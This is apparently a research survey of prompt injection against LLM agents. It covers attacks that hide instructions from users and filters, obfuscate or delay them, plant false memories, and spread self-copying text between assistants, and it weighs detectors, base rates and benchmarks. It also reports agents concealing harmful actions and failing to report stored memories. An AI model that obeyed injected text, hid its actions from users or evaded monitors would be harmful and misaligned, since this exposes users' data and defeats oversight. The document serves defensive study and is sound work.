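Ji and colleagues demonstrated privilege escalation between agents in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which several agents share messages. In their example, a user installs a web search agent from an outside source in a home where another agent controls the locks. The search agent has no tool for unlocking doors, but its hidden system prompt leads it to ask the other agents to unlock the front door whenever the user searches for something, and the lock agent complies. They found that injected text in a search result could make a benign search agent pass on the same request. They also reproduced the attacks on two other frameworks, including one in which agents message each other individually.

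*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) attributes such failures to implicit trust, in which an agent accepts another's message without checking the authority behind it. Limits on what the user authorised can also be lost when one agent passes a task to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but not whether the user asked for a payment.

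A handover like this can escalate privilege in two ways at once. The first agent received the invoice text as data, but the second received it as a request from a fellow agent, which gave the text more authority. The text also gained permissions, because the second agent could make payments and the first could not. The attacker did not need to jailbreak either agent, because paying invoices is part of a finance agent's normal work.

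## Defence evasion: hiding from people and filters, and what filters catch

An injected text can use an agent's permissions only if nothing stops it first. With the email assistant, the user might notice the piano seller's instruction in the message, a filter might flag the message before the model reads it, or a later check might block the resulting answer or tool call. Attackers evade each of these checks by exploiting the slight difference between what it examines and what the model acts on.

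| Who or what checks | What the check examines | The gap | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The page or message as displayed | The model also receives text that the display leaves out | AML.T0068 |
| A filter on incoming text | Text that resembles the filter's training examples | The model understands many other forms of text | AML.T0068 |
| A check on answers and tool calls | What the model does in the current turn | The instruction takes effect in a later turn | AML.T0094 |

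### Text that people do not see

Formatting can hide text in a web page or email from a person, but an application that extracts the words for a model may ignore the formatting and pass on the hidden text. MITRE lists tiny text, text in the background colour and hidden web page elements as ways to conceal instructions, along with placing them in an image's pixels or a file's metadata. Tool descriptions can also conceal instructions, because an agent may receive a longer description than the interface shows to the person approving the tool.

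A developer can keep hidden instructions from the model by giving it only the text that a person would see. This protection is limited because people often use an assistant to avoid reading the original. A user who asks for a summary of the seller's email may not notice even a plainly visible instruction until the assistant has acted on it.

Attackers also have a reason to manipulate the assistant's answer, because the user reads it. MITRE describes answers with a wrong citation, an invented one, or a genuine one that leads to material the attacker supplied. An attacker who already has the victim's login can also edit or delete messages in the chat history. Chat programs often load the history only when the user opens a conversation, so messages that someone else adds later may not appear on the screen.

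### Text that a filter does not recognise

Obfuscation changes the text of an instruction so that it no longer looks like the examples a filter was trained on, but keeps the meaning so that the model can still act on it. Damianakis and Psounis divide obfuscation into eight techniques, which include encoding the instruction, switching languages, altering individual characters and splitting the instruction into pieces.

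Decoding text before checking it removes part of the gap between what a filter can interpret and what the model can. To remove all of it, the filter would have to interpret every form of text that the model can, so it would need to be a capable language model itself. Developers do use language models as filters, but these also process the attacker's text, so an injection can target them. MITRE cites a 2025 Check Point Research report on malware that contained a prompt injection to evade AI detection.

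An attacker can also get past a filter without disguising anything. EchoLeak's email did so by resembling a message to a colleague. Ordinary office mail is full of requests to send reports and forward documents, so a filter that flagged every request would be unusable.

### Instructions that wait

Some agents cannot call sensitive tools during a turn in which they read untrusted data. Suppose the email assistant cannot send mail while it handles a stranger's message. The seller might then write an instruction for the assistant to act only when the user makes another request. In the first turn the assistant produces an ordinary summary, so a check on its output finds nothing wrong. In the next turn no new outside text arrives, so the application allows mail again, but the seller's instruction is still in the conversation.

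MITRE lists delayed execution as a separate technique and says the trigger may be a keyword or the next interaction. In the Gemini attacks on connected homes, the lights and boiler likewise responded only after the user's next ordinary message.

A developer can fix the control by keeping the restriction in place while the untrusted text, or anything the model derived from it, remains in the context. The assistant may then be unable to send mail for the rest of the conversation. A delayed attack is also harder to investigate, because the user sees an odd action follow an innocent request.

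### LLMail-Inject: attackers against a live defence

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which 839 people could revise their attacks to suit the defence. A benchmark with fixed attacks reveals little about evasion because it doesn't include such revision.

Each participant played an attacker writing to a simulated email assistant. To win, the attacker had to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. The email had to reach the model's context, get past the detector and produce a tool call with the right recipient and content. Participants knew which defence they faced and how it worked in general terms. After each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded, and failed attempts carried no penalty. They could not see the model's answer, the system prompt or the exact name of the email tool.

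The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and combined four tasks, two models (Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and several defences into 40 challenges. The tasks ranged from summarising two emails to handling a search that returned ten, and in the search task the attacker also had to extract a profit forecast from another message. The defences were a text classifier, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, a language model acting as judge, a method of marking untrusted text, and all four combined. For a second phase in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. The two phases drew 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different texts.

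In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded completely. The organisers also recorded what the model did with emails that the detectors flagged. About 24,400 submissions produced exactly the tool call the attacker wanted, and the detectors had flagged 21,400 of these, or 88%.

The model called the email tool in 19% of flagged submissions but only 4% of unflagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a trade-off where making a text less detectable also makes it less effective. That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. Some challenges had no detector and only marked untrusted text, so all their submissions count as unflagged, and the marking itself prevented many tool calls. The unflagged group also includes harmless emails that participants may have sent just to see how a defence responded.

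#### The mix of techniques

Damianakis and Psounis took their 4,000 LLMail-Inject templates from the first phase. The table compares them with the benchmark templates. Agent Security Bench supplies a large part of the benchmark templates, so the middle column gives approximate shares with it excluded.

| Class | Benchmark templates (%) | Without Agent Security Bench (%) | LLMail-Inject sample (%) |
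|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Structural spoofing | 35 | 32 | 76 |
| Obfuscation | 5 | 9 | 69 |
| Social engineering | 29 | 52 | 67 |
| Scenario framing | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| Output coercion | 8 | 15 | 12 |

The increases in obfuscation and structural spoofing are large whichever benchmark column is used. More than half of the increase in social engineering disappears when Agent Security Bench is excluded, so that increase reflects the choice of benchmark more than how attackers behave.

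Damianakis and Psounis caution that their sample pools all of the first phase's scenarios and defence levels, so it can't show whether, for example, the text classifier led attackers to use obfuscation while the judge led them to use social engineering. The sample also consists mostly of failures, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a similar competition achieved their objective. The shares therefore describe what attackers tried, which may not match what worked. They are still a good reason to distrust a filter tested only on benchmark templates, few of which contain any obfuscation.

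### How detectors work

A text classifier is usually a small model that developers train on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each text a score, and the application flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts, which are called false positives. Meta's PromptGuard 2, which has 86 million parameters, and Microsoft's Prompt Shield are classifiers of this kind.

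Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness as a test. The detector chooses a random secret key $k$ and gives a separate language model $g$ an instruction $q_k$ to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. That text is the data $d$. If $d$ contains an instruction, $g$ may follow it and fail to repeat the key, so the rule is

$$\text{flag } d \text{ if } k \notin g(q_k + d)$$

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved this method by training $g$ to be easier to hijack. The training alternates between searching for injected texts that mislead the application's model but leave the key intact, and teaching $g$ to lose the key when it reads them. In the paper's tests, DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of attacks, compared with up to 10% and 21% for ordinary known-answer detection. It is less effective when the attacker's task is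 the same as the user's. For instance, a seller who only wants a more flattering summary may need false claims rather than a new instruction. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) also reports a structural weakness in known-answer detection that further training does not easily fix.

TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced, examines a model's activations, the values it computes as it processes text. It records them once when the model has read only the user's request $u$, and again when the model has also read the data $d$. If $h$ stands for the activations at the last token, the detector uses the difference

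$$\Delta = h(u + d) - h(u)$$

A simple linear classifier then decides whether $\Delta$ looks like a change of task. This requires access to the model's internals, but it doesn't alter the model or rely on its answer, which might conceal the injected task. Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. TaskTracker's AUC was above 0.99 on six models, and the test set included kinds of attack absent from its training data.

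The simplest way to detect an injection is to ask a language model whether a text contains one. Models vary greatly in how well they do this. When Liu and colleagues tried it with Mistral-7B, a small model, it wrongly flagged between 89% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the task.

After LLMail-Inject, its organisers reran the detectors on every attack that had triggered the email tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. They also ran the detectors on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

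| Detector | First-phase attacks caught (%) | Second-phase attacks caught (%) | Enron emails wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (two versions) | 60.4 and 67.8 | 42.5 and 48.7 | 0.0 |
| TaskTracker using Phi-3 | 76.1 | 89.6 | 4.0 |
| TaskTracker using Phi-4 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 5.7 |
| Language model as judge | 99.4 | 96.5 | 5.0 |

The text classifier never flagged an Enron email but missed many attacks, and it did worse on the second-phase attacks. For the classifier and TaskTracker, the thresholds used for the last column may differ from those used for the other two. Flagging an email whenever any detector flagged it caught up to 99.8% of first-phase attacks, but also flagged 10% of the Enron emails.

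### Performance on unfamiliar text

A detector's published error rates often come from a test on the same datasets that supplied its training examples. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a 2026 paper on detection techniques, makes this point about classifiers with reported false-positive rates below 1%. Its example is PromptSentinel-X, which had a false-positive rate of 0.5% on 465 test records from the collection it was trained on.

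In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained attack detectors on the activations of language models, leaving out one dataset at a time and testing on the missing one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC dropped from 0.996 in a conventional test to 0.912. With three other models, it fell by 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so in a conventional test a detector could get the right answer by recognising the dataset. When the Enron emails were left out of training, the detector wrongly flagged 17% of them as attacks.

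Fomin also compared this detector with existing ones on indirect injections.

| Detector | Indirect injections caught (%) | Harmless texts wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3 | 0.4 |
| LlamaGuard | 27.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Fomin's detector, ordinary threshold | 66.7 | 6.8 |
| Fomin's detector, strict threshold | 53.1 | 3.7 |

Fomin works for the security company Zenity, and the detector from Fomin's own study performed best. LlamaGuard's poor result is unsurprising, since it is mainly meant to catch harmful content. The judge's result depended heavily on its instructions. With four other versions of those instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the version that caught the most also wrongly flagged 91% of one set of harmless emails.

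False-positive rates vary just as much with the choice of harmless text. PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged 0.4% of Fomin's harmless texts, but *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that it flagged 96% of a set of harmless requests to agents. (Semalith's developers license a competing detector.) *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts containing words common in injections. The Granite detector wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. A company whose staff write about computer security would therefore probably see a much higher rate of false alarms than the published averages.

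How many attacks a detector misses also depends on the test. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, measured how often attacks still succeeded with a detector in place. The detector DataSentinel reduced the success rate from 29% to 2% on the agent benchmark InjecAgent, but only from 42% to 32% on AgentDojo and from 40% to 39% on AgentDyn. A detector that flagged every input would reduce the rate to zero, and PIArena does not report how the detectors affected legitimate tasks.

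In a test reported in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (November 2026), PromptGuard 2 flagged all three plain jailbreak texts but none of 19 bundles of files from simulated attacks on agents. The test cut each bundle off after 512 tokens, so in some cases the classifier may never have received the injected part.

### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Even a filter with low error rates produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an organisation's assistants read 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 contain injected text. The filter catches 95% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which gives

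$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \text{ true alarms}$$

$$999{,}900 \times 0.01 = 9{,}999 \text{ false alarms}$$

The chance that a flagged document is malicious is therefore

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

An analyst would have to examine about 106 flagged documents to find one attack. Catching every attack would add only five true alarms, so improving detection would hardly reduce that number. For half of the alarms to be true, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 10,500.

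The next table applies published error rates to the same million documents. The rates come from different tests, so the results indicate only the scale of the problem.

| Filter | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter in the example | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| PromptGuard 2, in Fomin's test | 37 | 4,000 | 0.92% |
| Fomin's detector, ordinary threshold | 67 | 67,993 | 0.10% |
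| LLMail-Inject's judge, first phase and Enron emails | 99 | 49,995 | 0.20% |

Attacks may be rarer still on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found slightly over 12,000 injections, or about ten per million. At that rate, fewer than one in 1,000 of the example filter's alarms would be for real injections. But the scan could count only the injections it recognised, and a company that attackers target will encounter them at a higher rate than the web average.

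False alarms also accumulate within a single task. If an agent reads 50 tool results and the filter wrongly flags each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

The agent would fail to finish about two in five safe tasks if every alarm stopped it. Liu and colleagues warn that developers may eventually abandon a detector that raises many false alarms.

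### What filters are still good for

The base-rate calculation is a strong argument against sending every alarm to an analyst or blocking every flagged document, but a weaker one against having a filter at all. An application can respond to an alarm with less work or disruption, for example by summarising the document but asking the user before it sends anything. It can also pass flagged documents to a slower and more accurate check. If a second filter had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain.

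The mistakes are not independent in practice. If LLMail-Inject's detectors had erred independently on the Enron emails, together they would have wrongly flagged about 14% of them. They actually flagged 10%, so their mistakes overlapped more than independent mistakes would have. A second check would remove fewer false alarms than the calculation suggests, though it could still remove many.

Filters also make attacks take more effort. In LLMail-Inject's first phase, teams that succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts to first get past the text classifier, 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. The number of attempts varied very widely, and the averages exclude teams that gave up. In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place.

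A determined attacker can still get through a filter that catches nearly every attack. The judge caught 99.4% of first-phase attacks in the rerun, yet 32% of the teams that tried to evade it on the profit-forecast task with GPT-4o-mini succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of escaping the judge, an attacker would have a 95% chance of escaping at least once in 500 attempts.

Whether an attacker can make 500 attempts depends on the setting. The competition gave instant feedback and did not penalise failure, whereas a real attacker who emailed the same mailbox 500 times would attract attention. But an attacker who can download the detector or open an account with the same service can practise in private, then send only the version that works.

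The alarms are also useful as evidence. If the user discovers that the assistant sent the calendar to a stranger, an investigator can start with the documents the filter flagged in the hours beforehand, even if the application let them through. False alarms matter much less in that search, because the investigator already knows that an attack took place and roughly when.

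## Persistence and spread between sessions, users and systems

An investigator who traces an attack to the piano seller's email can delete the email, but this ends the attack only if the assistant has not already copied the seller's instruction elsewhere.

### Why an injection usually ends with the session

Reading a text does not change a language model, and the application builds a new context for each conversation. The injected text from the seller's email is therefore not in the user's next conversation unless the seller finds another way to get it there. An injection outlasts the session only if the application stores the text, or something the model wrote because of it, and later adds it to a new context.

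Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways for this to happen. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text waits in a mailbox, document or calendar until a search or a tool fetches it again. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text gets into the assistant's own memory, a set of notes about the user that the application adds to every later conversation. Suppose the seller's email leads the assistant to note that the user always pays deposits in advance. The context of conversation $n$ is then

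$$C_n = (s, m, u_n, d_n)$$

where $m$ is the memory. The user's messages and the data are new each time, but $m$ carries over, and the false note with it. In the incident table that Brodt and colleagues compiled, nine of the 17 persistent attacks depended on retrieval and six did not. The other two used a code repository and a single long session.

A text that waits for retrieval may never take effect. If each of the user's requests has a probability $q$ of bringing it back, the chance that it returns at least once in $n$ requests is

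$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at 5%, this probability is 64% after 20 requests and 92% after 50. A note in memory has $q = 1$, so it is in the model's context from the next conversation onwards. Brodt and colleagues write that this kind of persistence guarantees reactivation, but it guarantees only that the model will read the note. The model may still ignore it, or the user may never ask for anything the note affects.

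| | Text waiting in a mailbox or document | Note in the assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|
| When the model reads it | When a search or tool fetches it | In every later conversation |
| What an investigator finds | The attacker's own words, usually with a sender and date | A short note in the model's words, often with no source |
| Where to look | Anywhere the application can search | One list or a few files |
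| How to remove it | Delete the item and any copies, such as quoted replies | Delete the note; deleting the email has no effect on it |

Attacks are harder to recognise in memory, even though memory is easier to search, because a false note about deposits looks just like a true one.

### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a website could use prompt injection to plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

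Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more damaging demonstration by Rehberger in June. When the user asked ChatGPT about an untrusted web page or document, text in it led ChatGPT to save an instruction in memory. Every new conversation in the macOS app then contained that instruction. As in EchoLeak, the data left through the address of an image. The image was invisible, and its address contained the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

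The data leaked through images, a route Rehberger had reported in April 2023. That December, OpenAI began checking image addresses before displaying the images, but only in the web application. The macOS and Android apps came out later without the check. Because of memory, the leak affected every conversation instead of just one.

OpenAI fixed the macOS app in version 1.2024.247 in September 2024, and Rehberger published the attack on 20 September. The fix closed the route the attack used to send data out, but the address check still let small amounts of data through. A website or document could also still get ChatGPT to store a memory, so false information could persist. Rehberger advised users to review their memories regularly, delete suspicious ones, and use temporary chats or turn memory off if they did not want it.

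### Instructions that fetch new instructions

The effect of a stored instruction is normally fixed when the attacker writes it. But if the instruction tells the assistant to look up a page the attacker controls and follow what it finds there, the attacker can change the assistant's behaviour later by editing the page. This works only if the application fetches untrusted content from the internet. Brodt and colleagues found two demonstrations. In October 2024 Rehberger showed a ChatGPT memory that made the assistant repeatedly check public GitHub issues for new commands. In January 2026 an attack called Reprompt did something similar to Microsoft Copilot, though only for the length of a session.

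This makes the memory less informative to an investigator, because it records where the commands come from but not what they were, and the attacker may have replaced them since. But a defender can cut off the attacker's control simply by blocking one address, even while the note is still in memory.

### One email to a personal agent, July 2026

Rehberger's cases showed that an attacker could plant a memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works on newer agents that also act without being asked. Their main targets were OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files, and agents built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK. The attacker could send only one email, got no feedback, and did not know which model the victim used. The researchers trained a language model to write such emails by testing its attempts on a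 simulated agent they had built.

They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory ($I$), its visible response did not give this away ($H$), and the memory changed its behaviour in a later session without the email ($E$). Each of these is 1 or 0, and the success rate over $N$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,H_i\,E_i$$

The researchers delivered the 56 test cases through a real mail server among harmless emails and ran each case in two modes. In the foreground mode, a user asked the agent to check the inbox. In the background mode, the agent checked it on a schedule and contacted the user only if something met a condition the user had set.

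| Model | Memory stored, background (%) | Full success, background (%) | Memory stored, foreground (%) | Full success, foreground (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4 | 87.5 | 94.6 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 51.8 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 71.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4 | 91.1 | 89.3 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 42.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6 | 78.6 | 98.2 | 21.4 |

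The attack worked better in the background with every model, partly because the agent produced less output there. MiniMax-M2.5 stored nearly every false memory but tended to include its reasoning in its replies, which revealed most of the foreground attacks. Older techniques did much worse, and five kinds of hand-written injection stored no false memories on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The agents were also less willing to act on false memories about computer security than on ones about money or health. The researchers attribute this to safety training.

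These rates are probably too high for false memories in general. The researchers began with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which the false memory changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when they inserted it directly. They used 52 of these for training and 56 for the test. False memories that an attacker chose without that check would more often have no effect.

The experiment also weakens the distinction between the two kinds of persistence. Zhang and colleagues replaced the memory files with Mem0, a database that returns only the notes relevant to a request. The rate of full success in the background was still 85.7% on OpenClaw, compared with 87.5% with files. But the later request in each case was written to bring out that memory, so a search had a good chance of finding it. In ordinary use, a note in such a database might not be retrieved for a long time.

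Attackers have tried a cruder version outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported numerous attempts to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memories through links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The attacker's words then arrive in the user's own message, as they do when a website adds text to what a visitor copies and pastes. Microsoft's observation does not establish how many assistants went on to give biased advice.

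### Morris II and copying between users

An injection stored in an assistant's memory persists across one user's sessions. To reach other users, the injected text has to get the assistant to pass it on. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a laboratory example and named it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

The attack targets an email assistant that stores every message and uses relevant old ones to draft replies. The attacker's email enters the first user's store. When a third person later writes to that user, the assistant's search may return the attacker's email. If it does, the model copies the injected text into its reply, along with private details from other messages. The third person's assistant stores the reply, and the process can repeat from there.

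The researchers ran this on virtual machines, against an assistant they had written themselves. The mailbox held real emails from one of the researchers, 25 received and 25 sent. They had the assistant answer each received email with ten different amounts of retrieved context, 250 queries in all, and calculated the propagation rate as

$$\Pr[\text{retrieved}] \times \Pr[\text{copied, with private data} \mid \text{retrieved}]$$

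The results for Google's Gemini Pro show how the two factors pull against each other.

| Emails retrieved per reply | Injected email among them (%) | Text copied, with private data (%) | Emails received per new assistant affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10 | 100 | 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60 | 40–80 | 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100 | 0–30 | About 10 |

The rate at which the search returned the injected email reflects the small mailbox more than the attack. A random choice of 5 to 15 emails from 50 would include the injected one 10% to 30% of the time, at least as often as the search did. In a mailbox of 5,000, a random choice of 20 would include it only 0.4% of the time, so an attacker would need an email that the search ranks as relevant to many others. In a later revision, which used emails from Enron and varied how the injected email began, Cohen and colleagues report one new assistant affected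 for every five emails generated.

The 2025 version of the work reports a much more alarming rate of spread, with each affected assistant affecting 20 more within one to three days, depending on how much email its user sends. Cohen and colleagues' repository also lists a demonstration on Google's Gemini Workspace, so the mechanism is not confined to software the researchers wrote.

*AgentWorm* (March 2026) applied the idea to OpenClaw agents that exchange messages, using five models. It warns that real spread would be slower than in its testbed, because the constant stream of other messages in real channels would make the injected text less prominent, and some platforms would shorten or filter it.

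Of the attacks in this section, only the planting of recommendations has been reported in real attempts. Self-copying text has spread only in demonstrations, and the ChatGPT spyware, the memories that fetched new commands and the July 2026 emails were also demonstrations. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a larger scenario, in which dormant instructions reach many agents and a later message triggers destruction. Researchers had demonstrated each part, but Matsuoka found no public record of the full scenario.

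### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

Whether self-copying text becomes an epidemic depends on its reproduction number $R$, the average number of new systems that each affected system affects. For an email assistant, a simple version is

$$R = c \times v \times p$$

Here $c$ is the number of people the affected assistant writes to before someone cleans it up, $v$ is the share of them who use a vulnerable assistant that is not yet affected, and $p$ is the chance that a message passes the text on. If an assistant writes to 30 people, a quarter of them use such an assistant, and one message in five passes the text on, then $R = 30 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 = 1.5$.

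If $N_0$ assistants are affected at the start, the expected number of newly affected assistants in round $n$ is $N_0 R^n$. The table starts with ten affected assistants and shows the effect of halving $R$, for example by using a filter that stops half the copies.

| Round | New assistants affected, $R = 1.5$ | New assistants affected, $R = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 5.6 |
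| 5 | 76 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 577 | 0.6 |

With $R = 0.75$ the outbreak dies out after affecting about 40 assistants, including the original ten, whereas with $R = 1.5$ it grows until few vulnerable assistants remain. A filter that misses half of all attacks would protect a single mailbox poorly, but here it is enough to keep the outbreak small.

Halving $R$ stops the spread only if $R$ was below 2. If each assistant affected 20 others, halving would leave 10, and defenders would have to stop more than 95% of the copies to stop the spread. But the figure of 20 comes from a setting where the recipients use the same kind of assistant. If only one recipient in 30 used that kind, the same 20 working emails would affect about 0.7 new assistants.

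An average can also hide spread between different kinds of system. Suppose each email assistant affects 0.5 other email assistants and 0.6 coding assistants, and each coding assistant affects 0.5 other coding assistants and 0.6 email assistants. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, but the combined $R$ is 1.1. In a similar hypothetical case from Matsuoka, the combined $R$ is 1.092, and isolating the systems from outside messages and limiting what they store reduces it to 0.381.

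### Safeguards for memory and against spread

An attack through memory has to make the assistant save something, and the application can intervene before it does. Brodt and colleagues recommend asking the user to approve writes to long-term memory. They expect this to reduce the risk but not remove it, since users may approve a write by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker measure, in which the user's request also told the agent to report what it had checked and done.

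| Agent and model | Full success, ordinary request (%) | Full success, report requested (%) | Memory still stored, report requested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | 1.8 | 67.9 |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 51.8 | 3.6 | 87.5 |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4 | 19.6 | 94.6 |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2 | 23.2 | 33.9 |

Full success fell sharply, but mostly because the agents reported what they had done. They usually still stored the false memory, so the measure protects only a user who reads the report and deletes the entry. It also relies on a deceived model to describe its own actions, and Sonnet 4.6 did not report about two-thirds of the memories it stored. If the application's ordinary code notified the user of every memory change, the user would not have to rely on the model to report them. Background work needs a further rule, such as holding new memories until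 the user returns, because nobody is there to read a notice.

Automatic checks did badly in the same study. DataSentinel, the known-answer detector, missed 92% of the emails. AgentDoG, which audits an agent's whole record of actions, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude Code SDK. Saving a fact from an email is routine for a personal agent, so neither the email nor the action looks suspicious. Newer proposals such as *MemSentry* (2026) look for poisoned entries in the memory itself.

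A record of where each memory came from would help with both review and removal. The application can attach to every entry $i$ a list $\text{src}(i)$ of the messages, pages and files in the context when the model wrote it. If the model later writes a new entry after reading old ones, the new entry inherits their sources. When an email $e$ turns out to be malicious, the application can delete every entry for which

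$$e \in \text{src}(i)$$

This finds the false note about deposits even though the note contains none of the seller's words. The user could also see that a supposed personal preference came from a stranger. Matsuoka counts such records among the most reliable controls, but the lists of sources grow. An agent that reads fifty emails before it writes a note will list all fifty as sources, and deleting everything connected with one of them may remove many genuine memories.

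Cohen and colleagues built a detector for text that copies itself between users. It compares the model's input with its output, since self-copying text has to appear in both. In their tests it caught every worm, wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cases and added a delay of at most 38 milliseconds. Brodt and colleagues point out that it acts only after the first assistant is affected, and that it will need updating as attackers change how the text copies itself. The detector can still lower $p$, and faster clean-up lowers $c$.

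Cleanup has to cover every place where the injected text survives. If the user deletes the false memory but leaves the seller's email in the inbox, the next scheduled check may store it again. Replacing the model does not help, because the text is stored outside it, and restoring a backup can bring the false memory back. Some systems could reset their memory at regular intervals, which limits how long any attack lasts but also makes the assistant forget what the user wanted it to remember. Deleting the text does not recover data that has already been sent out, so a user who typed a password into an affected conversation still has to change that password.

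## How often attacks succeed, in tests and in the wild

Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions to LLMail-Inject succeeded completely, while emails meant to plant false memories succeeded 91% of the time against an agent running Grok 4.1 Fast. The two tests used different agents and defences, and they also counted attempts differently. The LLMail-Inject figure includes every participant's failed experiments, whereas the memory emails were written by a model that had already practised on a simulated agent. A success rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as an attempt and as a success, and what the attacker could learn along the way.

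### How a benchmark scores an agent

Many tests of defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each test combines a user task, which is an ordinary request, with an injected task, which is an action that the attacker wants and the user doesn't. AgentDojo gives the agent a simulated environment, such as a mailbox or a bank account, and puts the injected text in data that the agent is likely to read while working on the request. Ordinary code then checks the environment to see which tasks the agent completed.

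AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injected task in the same environment. The original banking environment had 16 user tasks and nine injected tasks, giving 144 tests. The four original environments had 629 tests in total.

For the email assistant, the user task might be to reply to the piano seller and propose a free afternoon, and the injected task might be to send the seller the user's calendar. The assistant can complete both tasks, either one or neither. Suppose 100 such tests turn out as follows.

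| | User's task completed | User's task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's task completed | 30 | 10 |
| Attacker's task not completed | 50 | 10 |

The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent completed the attacker's task:

$$\frac{30 + 10}{100} = 40\%$$

Usefulness under attack is the share in which it completed the user's task although the injected text was present:

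$$\frac{30 + 50}{100} = 80\%$$

A stricter version counts only the 50 tests in which the attacker also failed, because a user whose calendar was sent to a stranger is unlikely to consider the result a success. Usefulness without attack is measured by running the same user tasks on clean data.

Researchers need all three figures because a defence can improve one at the expense of another. An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. An assistant that stops work at any suspicious sentence may do well on clean data and never obey an attacker, but its usefulness under attack will be low, so anyone who can email the user could stop it from working.

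#### What counts as an attempt or a success

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which the agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attacker generally had to get the agent both to take a harmful action and to give the user a final answer that did not reveal it.

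After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a rate of 3.2%. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The successes were 12.8% of those submissions.

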